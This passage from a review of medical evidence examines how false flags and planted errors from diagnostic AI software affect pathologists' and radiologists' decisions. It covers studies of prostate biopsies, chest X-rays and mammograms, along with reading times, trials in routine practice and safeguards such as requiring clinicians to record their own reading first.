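Four studies of Paige Prostate are more relevant to the warning about overdiagnosis, because a false flag on benign tissue can become a false diagnosis of cancer. *Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version with three pathologists. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), two pathologists in Brazil reconsidered their joint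 diagnoses after seeing the software's results. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 pathologists and led to the software's FDA authorisation. *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) tested four pathologists in Portugal. Paige employees co-wrote all but the last of these papers.

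| Study | Specificity without and with AI | Sensitivity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raciti and colleagues, 2020 | 97% → 95% | 74% → 90% |
| da Silva and colleagues, 2021 | 100% → 98% | 94% → 97% |
| Raciti and colleagues, 2023 | 97.3% → 98.0% | 88.7% → 96.6% |
| Eloy and colleagues, 2023 | 93.9% → 92.8% | 96.8% → 95.5% |

Specificity fell slightly in three studies and rose slightly in one, and only the rise was statistically significant. If pathologists had accepted every flag, their specificity could not have exceeded the software's. In the 2023 study by Raciti and colleagues, the software's specificity was 94.8%, while pathologists using it reached 98.0%.

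That study is the most informative about false flags. The pathologists, only two of them specialists in urological pathology, read 610 slides, of which 420 were benign. For each slide, they recorded a diagnosis that they could not change, then saw the software's result and recorded a second diagnosis. They could also defer, for example to order a stain or consult a colleague. Because there was no gap between the two readings, few of the changes can be due to the ordinary variation in a pathologist's judgment that complicates studies with a washout period.

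The software wrongly flagged 22 benign slides, which the 16 pathologists read a total of 352 times. In 12 of these readings (3.4%), a pathologist who had called the slide benign changed the diagnosis to cancer. On the 398 benign slides that the software did not flag, pathologists made the same change in only three of 6,368 readings. The false flags therefore almost certainly caused most of the 12 errors.

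More often, pathologists who had called a slide benign deferred the diagnosis after seeing a false flag. Seven pathologists had correctly called one slide benign, but after seeing the flag, six deferred and one reported cancer. In practice, most of the deferrals would probably have led to an unnecessary stain or consultation and then to the right diagnosis.

The software also prevented false diagnoses. On a slide of normal seminal vesicle, five pathologists reported cancer and three deferred. After they saw that the software had not flagged it, five called it benign and three deferred. Across the study, pathologists changed 15 readings of benign slides from cancer to benign and 15 from benign to cancer, so these cancelled out. Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, so the rise in specificity must have come from pathologists who replaced a false cancer diagnosis with a deferral.

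Counting deferrals differently makes the benefit less certain. The FDA describes a study of 16 pathologists and 527 slides, apparently a subset of the same data. According to Innolitics, this analysis counted a deferral as a positive result. The difference in specificity was 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 3.4, so specificity may not have really changed.

In the earlier calculation, *s* is the share of flags that pathologists accept unchecked, and *c* is the share of false flags that they recognise when they check. The 2023 study's design kept *s* at zero because every pathologist had already read the slide. The 3.4% figure suggests that *c* can be high under these conditions, but it excludes pathologists who had already mistaken the tissue for cancer and whose error a false flag then reinforced.

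In Da Silva and colleagues' study, the software flagged tissue from 11 of the 50 men without cancer (22%). If false flags were independent, six samples per man at 93% specificity would lead to 35% of men being flagged. The lower figure fits the idea that false flags cluster in certain patients. Atrophy accounted for more than half of the false flags, and adenosis for two. The pathologists' specificity fell from 100% to 98% because they judged more benign samples suspicious and sent them for immunohistochemistry. With that further test, none of the men would have received a false cancer diagnosis.

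The software also found tumours that three pathologists had missed in four men. Da Silva and colleagues count these as correct upgrades, but all four were small GG1 tumours, so some may have been overdiagnosis in the strict sense.

Eloy and colleagues used harder slides, 105 from 41 men, all of which had needed immunohistochemistry when the laboratory first reported them. Four general pathologists read the slides alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the software. They could see the immunohistochemistry whenever they would have ordered it in practice. With the software, only five of their 420 diagnoses switched between cancer and no cancer, but all five went from right to wrong, producing three false cancer diagnoses and two missed cancers.

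Two of the three false diagnoses concerned the same 0.7 mm group of glands, which the reference pathologists considered suspicious but not enough for a diagnosis of cancer. Two of the four pathologists reached the same conclusion without the software. After using the software, which marked the glands as cancer, both reported a GG1 tumour, measuring it at 2.5 and 3.0 mm. Across the study, reports of suspicious glands short of cancer fell from 34 to 23. Eloy and colleagues interpret this as reduced uncertainty, but the two pathologists' initial uncertainty about these glands matched the reference diagnosis.

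Five changes are too few to show that the software did harm, especially since the pathologists also used a different slide viewer in the second round. However, the two pathologists who settled disputed diagnoses had access to the software's results, which would tend to bring the reference diagnoses closer to the software's and so make the software's errors harder to detect.

### Deliberate false alarms in radiology

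The pathology studies relied on errors that the software happened to make. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted errors deliberately. They told six radiologists that the study was testing several AI programs on chest X-rays, but there was no AI. The researchers had chosen the result for each of the 90 X-rays, including eight false alarms and four missed cancers. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

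The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI. The analysis includes five of the six radiologists, because the sixth had guessed that the researchers were studying the radiologists' behaviour.

| Session | Unnecessary scans after false alarms | Cancers without follow-up after planted misses |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | 3% |
| AI result kept on file | 86% | 33% |
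| AI result not kept | 81% | 27% |
| AI result kept, suspicious area boxed | 81% | 21% |

The rise in recommended scans from 51% to 86% is strong evidence that false alarms can change doctors' decisions, but weaker evidence that they lead to false cancer diagnoses. The X-rays with false alarms must have looked doubtful, since the radiologists recommended a scan in half of the readings even without AI. A follow-up scan is also a precaution, closer to a pathologist ordering a stain than to one reporting cancer. The 2023 prostate study fits this comparison, because false flags there led to many more requests for information than cancer diagnoses.

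Unnecessary scans were slightly less common when the radiologists believed nobody would keep the AI's result (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when a disagreement would remain on file. If pathologists react the same way, keeping the records that patients wanted in Browning and colleagues' survey could make pathologists more reluctant to reject false flags. But the difference was only about two of the 40 readings, and the radiologists knew they faced no legal risk in an experiment.

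Boxing the suspicious area reduced missed cancers from 33% to 21% (p = 0.04), even though there was no box on the X-rays where the AI was made to miss a cancer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more to spend on searching the images marked normal. The reduction in unnecessary scans was not statistically significant. The radiologists all used the boxes in the last session, after seeing the same X-rays three times, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

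Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect in mammography, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites when discussing experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. A wrong BI-RADS rating is not necessarily a false diagnosis of cancer, and real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

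Other work suggests that wrongly reassuring results are at least as dangerous as false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography study in which, when the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it found the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who did not.

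*Augmentation or erosion?* also reports an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's mistaken opinion might therefore mislead a pathologist about as much as a mistaken AI flag, but one AI program can repeat the same error in every laboratory that uses it.

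Wrong advice can also come as written text, as it would in an AI-drafted pathology report. In a randomised trial described in the same review, 44 doctors could consult a chatbot while working through six written cases. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the chatbot's advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately. The cases involved no slides, so the trial is only indirect evidence about drafted pathology reports.

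### Rejecting good advice

Pathologists can also trust AI too little. In a study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, pathologists reported high-grade dysplasia in 15 readings of laryngeal carcinoma even though the software had correctly identified the carcinoma, usually with high confidence. These errors were three times as common as cases in which a pathologist missed a carcinoma with AI after finding it without AI, but they made up only about 6% of the 264 readings in which the software was right about carcinoma.

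Even a careful, open-minded pathologist can make such errors. A pathologist who examines the tissue, sees no invasion and reports dysplasia has done what morphological verification requires. The reader was wrong by the standard of two specialists, on a distinction that pathologists find difficult. A safeguard that encourages pathologists to overrule the software will therefore cause some missed cancers as well as prevent some false diagnoses of cancer.

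The same pathologists disagreed with the software in 32% of all assisted readings, and they corrected an error by the software in only about 30% of those disagreements. In the rest, the pathologist was wrong, whether or not the software was right. When the software was right and the pathologist wrong, the disagreement was mostly over whether tissue was normal or had low-grade dysplasia, a subjective distinction with little effect on treatment.

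Raciti and colleagues' 2020 study allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of error. Its three pathologists had to classify each of 232 slides as benign or cancerous, first alone and about four weeks later with the software. With the software they made 48 errors, but it had been right in 36 of those cases, so they would have done better if they had been more willing to follow it.

Of those 36 errors, 17 were on slides that the pathologists had read correctly without the software. Correct advice is unlikely to have misled them, so these changes mostly reflect ordinary variation between readings. They amount to 2.5% of the 675 readings in which the software was right. When the software was wrong, pathologists went from right to wrong in five of 21 readings (24%). The seven slides used in those 21 readings may have been harder than average, but the difference is large enough to suggest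 that wrong advice had an effect.

Pathologists can disagree with software for reasons other than distrust. In Eloy and colleagues' study, pathologists agreed completely with the software in 89% of readings of negative slides but only 32% of readings of cancers, mainly because they could not adjust its measurement of tumour length and so rejected the number and measured again. General scepticism about the software also does not reliably protect pathologists from its errors. Eloy and colleagues describe one pathologist as lacking confidence in the software, yet this pathologist was one of the two who changed their diagnosis of the 0.7 mm group of glands to cancer.

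Doctors in other fields have also failed to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

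### How far reading tests resemble practice

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments, so participants may have been readier to accept a flag, knowing that a false diagnosis of cancer would harm nobody. They also knew that researchers would compare their answers with a reference, and Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that their performance would be compared with their peers'. Expecting to be assessed may have made participants check more carefully than usual.

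The experiments also left out some of the tests that pathologists normally use to settle doubt. In Kiani and colleagues' study, pathologists had no immunohistochemistry, scans or blood tests, which can help distinguish the two liver cancers. In the 2023 prostate study, pathologists could say that they needed a stain but were never shown one. Eloy and colleagues did provide stained slides, and two pathologists still changed their diagnosis of the 0.7 mm group of glands from suspicious to cancer.

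The AI was wrong unusually often in some of the experiments. Bernstein and colleagues made 13% of the AI's results wrong, and Kiani and colleagues' software was wrong in about 16% of assisted readings. Participants who noticed this may have become more careful than they would be with a more accurate tool. A pathologist who has seen a thousand correct flags may check the next one less closely, and experiments lasting a few hours cannot reproduce that experience.

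Like the experiments on time pressure, these studies also provide no estimate of how often a busy pathologist would sign without examining the tissue.

The table sorts the studies by the kind of error that followed wrong advice. It leaves out Meyer and colleagues, who reported average accuracy.

| Study | Missed cancer | False cancer | Wrong type or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, larynx | Yes, in five readings that were right without AI | No, pathologists corrected the three false labels reported | Not tested separately |
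| Kiani and colleagues, liver | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, odds of a right diagnosis fell to a quarter |
| Raciti and colleagues, prostate, 2020 | Five reversals, missed and false cancers not clearly separated | See previous column | Not tested |
| da Silva and colleagues, prostate | No clear evidence | No, but more benign samples needed stains | Not tested |
| Raciti and colleagues, prostate, 2023 | No reversals from cancer to benign after wrong advice | Yes, in 12 of 352 readings with a false flag | Not tested |
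| Eloy and colleagues, prostate | Two more with AI, cause unclear | Three more with AI, two after the software marked the glands | No significant change in grading accuracy |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes, as cancers without follow-up | Only as unnecessary scans | Not tested |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Yes, at every level of experience |
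| Eye-tracking study, mammograms | Yes, sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% | Not reported | Not tested |

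## Reading times and studies in routine practice

Accepting an AI result without looking at the tissue takes less time than checking it, so an unusually fast reading may be a sign that the pathologist skipped the check. Hospitals that have adopted AI can also compare their diagnoses from before and after the change. Both kinds of evidence are closer to everyday work than most of the experiments, but neither records what pathologists look at.

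### Faster readings

In a 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, pathologists needed four to six minutes per slide to diagnose and grade prostate cancer and estimate its extent without AI, but less than one minute with it. This led Egevad and colleagues to suspect that the pathologists had largely accepted the AI's results.

Some of the saving probably came from measurement, which software can do almost instantly. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence*, also write that the four to six minutes covered grading and measurement as well as diagnosis, but neither review divides the saving between these tasks. Jeong and colleagues write that pathologists "typically" needed that long, so the starting figure may be an estimate of normal practice rather than a timing of the same slides.

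In the study by Eloy and colleagues, pathologists working without AI took a median of 100.5 seconds to read a slide without cancer and 253.5 seconds to read one with cancer. The extra two and a half minutes presumably went mostly on grading, measuring and recording the tumour. If Huang's software had done all of that work, it would have cut a four-minute reading to about a minute and a half, and a six-minute reading to about three and a half. Automatic measurement and grading could therefore explain at least half of the saving, but probably not all of it. This estimate is rough because Eloy and colleagues chose difficult slides and had the pathologists fill in a long spreadsheet for each one.

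Even so, a reading of under a minute does not prove that anyone skipped the tissue. In *Artificial intelligence system shows performance at the level of uropathologists* (Jung, Jin and colleagues, 2022), one general pathologist graded 593 prostate slides with and without AI, averaging 36.8 seconds per slide with it and 55.7 without. Without AI the pathologist had no result to accept, so a pathologist can evidently read and grade a slide in under a minute.

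Good accuracy does not prove that pathologists checked the tissue, either. Jeong and colleagues report comparable or higher accuracy for every study in their table, including Huang's. But in Jung and colleagues' study, the pathologist's agreement with three specialists on the grade group rose from a kappa of 0.621 to 0.741 with AI, and the software alone reached 0.713. Copying every grade from the software would therefore have made the pathologist both faster and more accurate. The pathologist's kappa with AI was only slightly higher than the software's, which is weak evidence that the pathologist did more than copy.

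Other researchers found smaller time savings, which leave more time for checking. In *Evaluation of the use of combined artificial intelligence and pathologist assessment*, Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020) tested 20 pathologists on 240 biopsies and found that review time fell by 13.5% with AI assistance. Agreement with specialists rose from 69.7% to 75.3% overall and from 72.3% to 78.5% on GG1 biopsies, so faster reading did not increase overgrading of GG1 tumours. Eloy and colleagues' pathologists spent 22% less time, saving about 18 seconds on a negative slide and 47 on a slide with cancer. They used a different slide viewer in the second round and had seen the slides before, which may account for some of the time saved.

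A much larger reduction, the 65.5% attributed to da Silva and colleagues, comes from a study that compared the software with pathologists and did not measure pathologists working with it. Eloy and colleagues call the reduction "possible", and Jeong and colleagues class the software with tools that filter out images needing no further review. Pathologists could save that much only by leaving some slides unread, which means accepting negative results unchecked as a matter of policy.

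The savings may disappear in ordinary work. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports the CONFIDENT-P trial, in which pathologists read biopsies from 82 patients, alternating every two weeks between working with and without AI. The median time per slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). This gives no sign that pathologists hurried through slides because software had already read them, although a median can hide a minority of very short readings. Working with AI may also have taken longer because pathologists had to decide whether they needed an extra stain, whereas without AI they had the stains anyway.

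The sister trial on lymph nodes, CONFIDENT-B, had the opposite result. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues timed 15 readings with AI and 12 without. Readings averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without, even though the specimens in the AI group had more slides (11.7 on average, compared with 7.5). This is about 19 seconds per slide with AI and 49 without.

The software made an average of 10.5 marks on each slide the pathologists reviewed, or about 123 in a typical timed specimen. If the pathologists had spent all 19 seconds per slide on the marks, they would have had 1.8 seconds for each. Most of the false marks were on things that a breast specialist recognises at once, such as blood vessels and nerves, and one glance can take in several marks. The pathologists may therefore have checked every mark, as they said they did, but they had very little time for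 the unmarked tissue. One pathologist accounted for 23 of the 27 timings, so the timings may reflect that person more than the software.

| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, prostate | 4–6 minutes per slide | Under 1 minute | Comparable or higher, according to Jeong and colleagues |
| Jung and colleagues, prostate | 55.7 seconds per slide | 36.8 seconds | Agreement on grade rose |
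| Steiner and colleagues, prostate | Not given in seconds | 13.5% less | Agreement on grade rose |
| Eloy and colleagues, prostate | 139 seconds per slide | 108.5 seconds | No significant change |
| Flach and colleagues, prostate | 112 seconds per slide | 139 seconds | False positives not counted |
| Van Dooijeweert and colleagues, lymph nodes | 6 minutes 4 seconds per specimen | 3 minutes 41 seconds | Fewer small metastases missed, false positives not counted |

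### Trials that tested only the negative results

CONFIDENT-B could not count false-positive readings, because pathologists ordered a confirming stain only when they had found no cancer. They reported cancer without a stain in 15 of the 100 specimens they read with AI and 19 of the 90 they read without it. The trial did not independently test those 34 reports.

False positives would have mattered to these patients, because a metastasis larger than a tiny cluster of cells generally leads to further treatment. Testing each of the 34 specimens for them with one stain would have cost only €850, at the trial's estimate of €25 per stain, compared with the €33,275 the hospital spent on stains during the trial.

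*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, an account from the same hospital in Utrecht, helps to explain the choice. Trials need a reference standard that fits into daily work. Tumour detection had one, because the laboratory already stained all negative cases, but grading did not. The staining exposes missed cancers because those were the laboratory's concern before it used AI.

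CONFIDENT-P has the same gap. Pathologists using AI stained every slide they considered negative, but stained the others only if they felt the need. For each cancer detected, the risk of using stains was 45% lower per patient and 59% lower per slide than without AI. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a 2026 review, describes this as reducing stains while maintaining diagnostic safety. The design supports that description for missed cancers, but provides little evidence about false diagnoses of cancer.

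Hospitals that adopt this practice could lose a check they now have. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues surveyed 16 Dutch laboratories, about a third of the country's laboratories, and found that 12 always stained these lymph nodes before a pathologist viewed the slides. If those 12 began staining only the negative nodes, a pathologist who mistook harmless cells for cancer would no longer have a stained slide to reveal the mistake.

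### Changed grades in two Dutch hospitals

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) followed 130 consecutive cases of suspected prostate cancer at two Dutch hospitals between January and June 2025. One of three specialists read each biopsy without AI, then saw the results of Paige's software and gave a second opinion. The study compared the two opinions on 283 entries, since a case could have more than one.

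The specialists changed their minds about whether there was cancer in only four of the 283 entries, all involving GG1 tumours. If all four had gone from benign to cancer, the AI would have added a cancer diagnosis to about 4% of the roughly 100 entries without tumour. That rate would be high if the diagnoses were false, but four entries are too few to estimate it reliably.

Grade groups changed much more often, in 30 of 182 entries with tumour (16.5%). Of these, 24 changed by one step and six by two. Eleven changes were between GG1 and GG2, a distinction that often decides whether a patient has surveillance or treatment. In Eloy and colleagues' study, pathologists gave a different grade group in 26% of cancers when they reread them with AI after at least two weeks. The Dutch specialists reconsidered each case just after reading it, so ordinary variation between readings should explain less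 of the change.

The study used the unaided reading as its reference, so it can't show whether the AI corrected grades or made them worse. A change from GG1 to GG2 could be overgrading or a useful correction, depending on which grade was right. The specialists also became more confident in their grades, which would happen in either case. The paper concludes that AI may help to ensure more accurate patient management, although it measured how the AI influenced the grades and not whether they were accurate.

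The specialists had already read each biopsy before seeing the AI's result, so the study also could not test whether they would accept an AI diagnosis without checking the tissue. It did show that they changed their grades far more readily than their diagnoses of cancer in response to AI. If pathologists who see the AI's result first behave similarly, AI may cause overgrading more often than false-positive diagnoses of cancer.

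### Articulate Pro

Browning and colleagues conducted their survey as part of Articulate Pro, a study of Paige's software at three English hospitals. The study covered 1,613 prostate biopsy cases over about two years from June 2022. Eleven specialist pathologists took part, and eight answered the survey at the end. The pathologists first worked without AI. Later they locked in their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and in the final phase they could consult the AI at any time. Paige helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

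Two hospitals completed the phase in which pathologists made their own diagnosis first, with 386 cases. The third gave up after 11 because entering the data and resolving disagreements took too long. The protocol required a stain or a colleague's opinion when the pathologist and the software disagreed in a way that might matter. Pathologists had to take this step in 142 cases and chose to in another 16. The final report kept the pathologist's first diagnosis in 137 of these 158 cases (87%) and differed from it in the other 21.

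Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade, 12 of them upwards and seven downwards. In ten of the 19, the final grade differed from both the pathologist's first grade and the software's, in some cases matching a colleague's opinion. The software's grade was higher than the final one in eight of those ten. In two cases the pathologist had chosen GG3 and the software GG4, but the colleague's review led to GG2. Accepting the software's grade in those two cases without a second opinion would have moved the pathologist further from the final grade.

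The colleagues knew what both the pathologist and the software had proposed, so their opinions were not independent. Local boards judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. In one of the five, the tumour's grade was changed from GG2 to GG3, the hospital did not offer surveillance, and surgeons removed the patient's prostate.

In another case, AI influenced a pathologist who had not yet seen its result. The pathologist noticed a tiny group of glands, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain, but recorded a benign diagnosis and waited, knowing that the software would flag the glands if they looked suspicious. The software flagged them, and the final diagnosis was a GG1 tumour, which put the patient under surveillance. Browning and colleagues caution against describing such a tumour as one that the pathologist missed and AI found. A diagnosis that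 a pathologist records before opening the AI's results is therefore not quite the same as one made without AI.

#### When the AI's result was visible from the start

Pathologists had more opportunity to skip checks in the final phase, which covered 604 cases, because they could see the AI's result from the start. At the two hospitals that completed both AI phases, the software and the final report agreed on whether a case contained cancer or suspicious glands in 91% of cases when pathologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result, and in 97% when they could see it from the start.

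The change was largest in benign cases. In the earlier phase, the software flagged 22 of the 65 cases (34%) that pathologists finally reported as benign, compared with 13 of 101 (13%) in the later phase. Browning and colleagues think the change is most likely due to the small number of benign cases. But at one hospital the software's specificity rose from 59% (confidence interval 42–74%) to 90% (80–96%). These intervals do not overlap, so chance is not a convincing explanation there.

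The software was the same in both phases. Pathologists who saw a flag first may have become more willing to report suspicious glands or cancer, which would make some of the software's false flags appear correct. The study could not detect this because its reference standard was the final report. Browning and colleagues suggest a different possibility, that pathologists in the earlier phase overthought doubtful cases because they knew the software was about to check them.

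The share of benign reports rose from 17% to 20% at these two hospitals. It should have fallen if pathologists had begun accepting many more false flags, so the rise counts against the first explanation. However, the patients were different in each phase, and those differences could hide a modest effect.

### Cancer rates before and after AI

More overdiagnosis should eventually raise the number of cancers a hospital reports. The GG1 rate is especially informative because false-positive diagnoses and tiny harmless tumours would both probably appear mostly as GG1. Articulate Pro reports the overall cancer rate and the GG1 rate for the phase without AI and the phase with full access to it. The percentages below are shares of all biopsy cases, including the benign ones.

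| Hospital | Cancer without AI | Cancer with AI | GG1 without AI | GG1 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 231 of 303 (76%) | 257 of 336 (76%) | 23 (8%) | 27 (8%) |
| B | 97 of 136 (71%) | 118 of 157 (75%) | 29 (21%) | 32 (20%) |
| C | 76 of 125 (61%) | 76 of 111 (68%) | 10 (8%) | 8 (7%) |
| All three | 404 of 564 (72%) | 451 of 604 (75%) | 62 (11%) | 67 (11%) |

The GG1 rate hardly changed, which is the best evidence so far that specialists can use this software without a large rise in overdiagnosis. A rough 95% interval for the change extends about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a rise of 35 GG1 diagnoses per 1,000 cases is still possible. For cancer as a whole, the interval runs from a fall of two points to a rise of eight.

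Grades did not rise overall either. GG3 to GG5 tumours made up 38% of cancers without AI and 35% with it. Browning and colleagues found no statistically significant change in diagnoses or grades at any of the hospitals.

Differences between the patients in the two phases could have hidden an effect of AI or been mistaken for one. At hospital A, the share of patients whose MRI scan had the highest suspicion score rose from 41% to 50%, so more cancers should have been found with or without AI. The hospitals also differed from each other far more than any of them changed between phases. Hospital B reported GG1 tumours in about a fifth of its cases, well over twice the rate at the other two.

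Pathologists' use of stains changed much more than their diagnoses. They ordered immunohistochemistry in 36% of cases without AI and 21% with it, and the fall was statistically significant at every hospital. Browning and colleagues attribute this to greater certainty. That certainty may have been justified, but a stain is one of the few tests that can show that the AI has flagged cancer wrongly, and the study had no expert panel to check whether any of the cancer diagnoses were false positives. Second opinions at hospital A also fell, from 8.3% to 5.7% of cases, though this could be due to chance.

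The pathologists seem not to have noticed how much their habits had changed. Only one of the eight who answered the survey agreed that AI might reduce requests for stains, and six were neutral. Ordering a stain is a deliberate act, so if they could overlook such a large fall in their own requests, their accounts of how carefully they check flags are unlikely to be precise.

Cases also moved through hospital A about 30 hours faster with AI, but this is a poor measure of checking because it runs from the specimen's arrival to the signed report and includes any wait for stains. Timers in the study's software are more relevant, and at hospital A they recorded less activity by pathologists with AI, especially on complex cases and those with suspicious glands. Careful checking matters most in these cases, but they are also where avoiding an unnecessary stain saves the most work.

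In 2024, Santa-Rosario and colleagues reported on three years of using Ibex's software as a second reader at a laboratory in Puerto Rico. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* gives the software's specificity there as 96.7% and its sensitivity as 96.6%. These figures measure the software's accuracy, not how pathologists responded to its false flags.

Comparing biopsies with prostates that surgeons later remove is a better test of overgrading, because a pathologist can examine the whole tumour. *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025) takes this approach with Paige's software. One of its two groups consisted of 25 men whose pathologists read the biopsies without AI. Browning and colleagues cite earlier research on the same software in which biopsy grades matched the removed prostates more closely when pathologists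 used AI. This is encouraging, but such studies leave out men whose biopsies were benign and men who choose surveillance, many of whom have GG1 tumours.

### Measuring the checks themselves

Slide-viewing software can record which area is on the screen, at what magnification and for how long. Researchers could use these logs to count how often pathologists sign a report without opening a flagged area, which would directly estimate *s*, the share of flags that pathologists accept unchecked. They could also see whether *s* rises late in the day or when the caseload is heavy.

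Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists* describes research that shows this is feasible. The researchers recorded how eight pathologists moved around slides and zoomed in and out. Because pathologists drift across a slide or overshoot the area they want, the researchers kept only the moments that suggested deliberate attention, such as lingering over one view. They compared these moments with eye-tracking data to confirm that the pathologists had been looking there. They collected the logs to train an AI model, but a hospital could use the same method to study whether pathologists check the tissue.

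Eye tracking is more precise than viewer logs, because a flagged gland can be on the screen without the pathologist looking at it. But it needs extra equipment, and pathologists who know a camera is following their eyes may check more carefully than usual. Viewer logs can run unnoticed during ordinary work, if the pathologists have agreed to them.

The time a pathologist spends on a flagged area is an imperfect measure of whether they checked it. One pathologist may recognise a tissue fold at low magnification in half a second, which is a proper check, while another may look at a group of doubtful glands for a minute and still defer to the software. A short look is more worrying when the flagged tissue resembles cancer closely enough to need high magnification, so researchers would have to sort the flags by difficulty before comparing times.

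Override rates, the share of AI results that pathologists reject, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the software raised 294 correct flags and 35 false ones. If pathologists check every flag, recognise 90% of the false ones and never reject a correct one, they override 9.6% of flags. If they skip one check in five, they override 7.7%. A laboratory would need more than 3,000 flags in each of two periods to distinguish those rates reliably, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients could easily cause a change of the same size. The rate is much more useful if someone also establishes which flags were false.

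Of these studies, Articulate Pro comes closest to providing such data. In the final phase, pathologists reported 13 cases as benign although the software had flagged them, so they did not accept every flag. Browning and colleagues do not report how many other false flags became diagnoses, or whether the pathologists opened the flagged areas before they signed the report.

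## Safeguards built into the reading of a case

A laboratory can make skipped checks rarer or less harmful without knowing how often they happen. Each safeguard below acts mainly on one part of the earlier calculation: the number of false flags, the share that pathologists accept unchecked, or the share they recognise as false when they check. Most of the experiments come from other branches of medicine, so applying them to biopsies takes some judgment.

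### Reading first

Egevad and colleagues propose requiring pathologists to enter their own diagnosis, and the grade of any cancer, before the software shows its result. They expect this to keep pathologists focused and preserve their skills. Pathologists could amend the entry afterwards, and Egevad and colleagues think it would be wrong to forbid this when the AI has found a tumour that the pathologist obviously overlooked.

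According to Browning and colleagues, the FDA authorised Paige's detection software as a second reader. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, a study of stomach biopsies, describes second reading as a standard approach in FDA guidance on evaluating such tools.

Suppose a man has 12 cores, each on its own slide. The pathologist reads all 12, records a GG1 tumour on slide 4 and calls the rest benign. The software then shows its results: GG2 on slide 4, and flags on slides 7 and 9. The pathologist rechecks all three. On slide 4, the glands that the software labelled pattern 4 only look fused because they were cut at an angle, so the grade stays at GG1. On slide 9, a stain shows basal cells around some crowded glands, so they are benign. Slide 7 contains a 1 mm GG1 tumour that the pathologist had overlooked and now adds to the report.

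If the software's results had been on the screen from the start, the pathologist would have expected some pattern 4 on slide 4 and cancer on slide 9, and would have had no earlier judgment to compare with the software's. The correction on slide 7 is accurate, but in a man with no other tumour it could have been overdiagnosis in the strict sense.

### Advice before, during or after the first judgment

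The most detailed comparison comes from veterinary medicine. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

The radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the X-rays first. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could compare findings just below and just above that cutoff. The share reported rose from 20% to 48% among radiologists who saw the flags at once, and from 25% to 40% among those who read first. The reading-first group changed very few answers after seeing the AI, so much of its rise probably came from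 the X-rays. The difference between the two rises, 13 percentage points, is a better guide to the effect of the flags.

The radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI when they read the case first, whether the AI was right or wrong. The first two rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, where the reference answers are most reliable.

| False-positive rate | AI shown at once | Reading first |
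|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| When the AI was right | 4% | 6% |
| All findings in the study | 8% | 9% |

These differences are small, and the experiment had too few participants to confirm them, but they show why reading first does not necessarily reduce false positives overall. This AI had a false-positive rate of 6%, lower than either group of radiologists, so radiologists who resisted it missed more good corrections than bad ones. Prostate pathology may be different. In the 2023 study by Raciti and colleagues, unaided pathologists had a higher specificity than the software, so relying on their own judgment would have produced fewer false diagnoses than accepting every flag.

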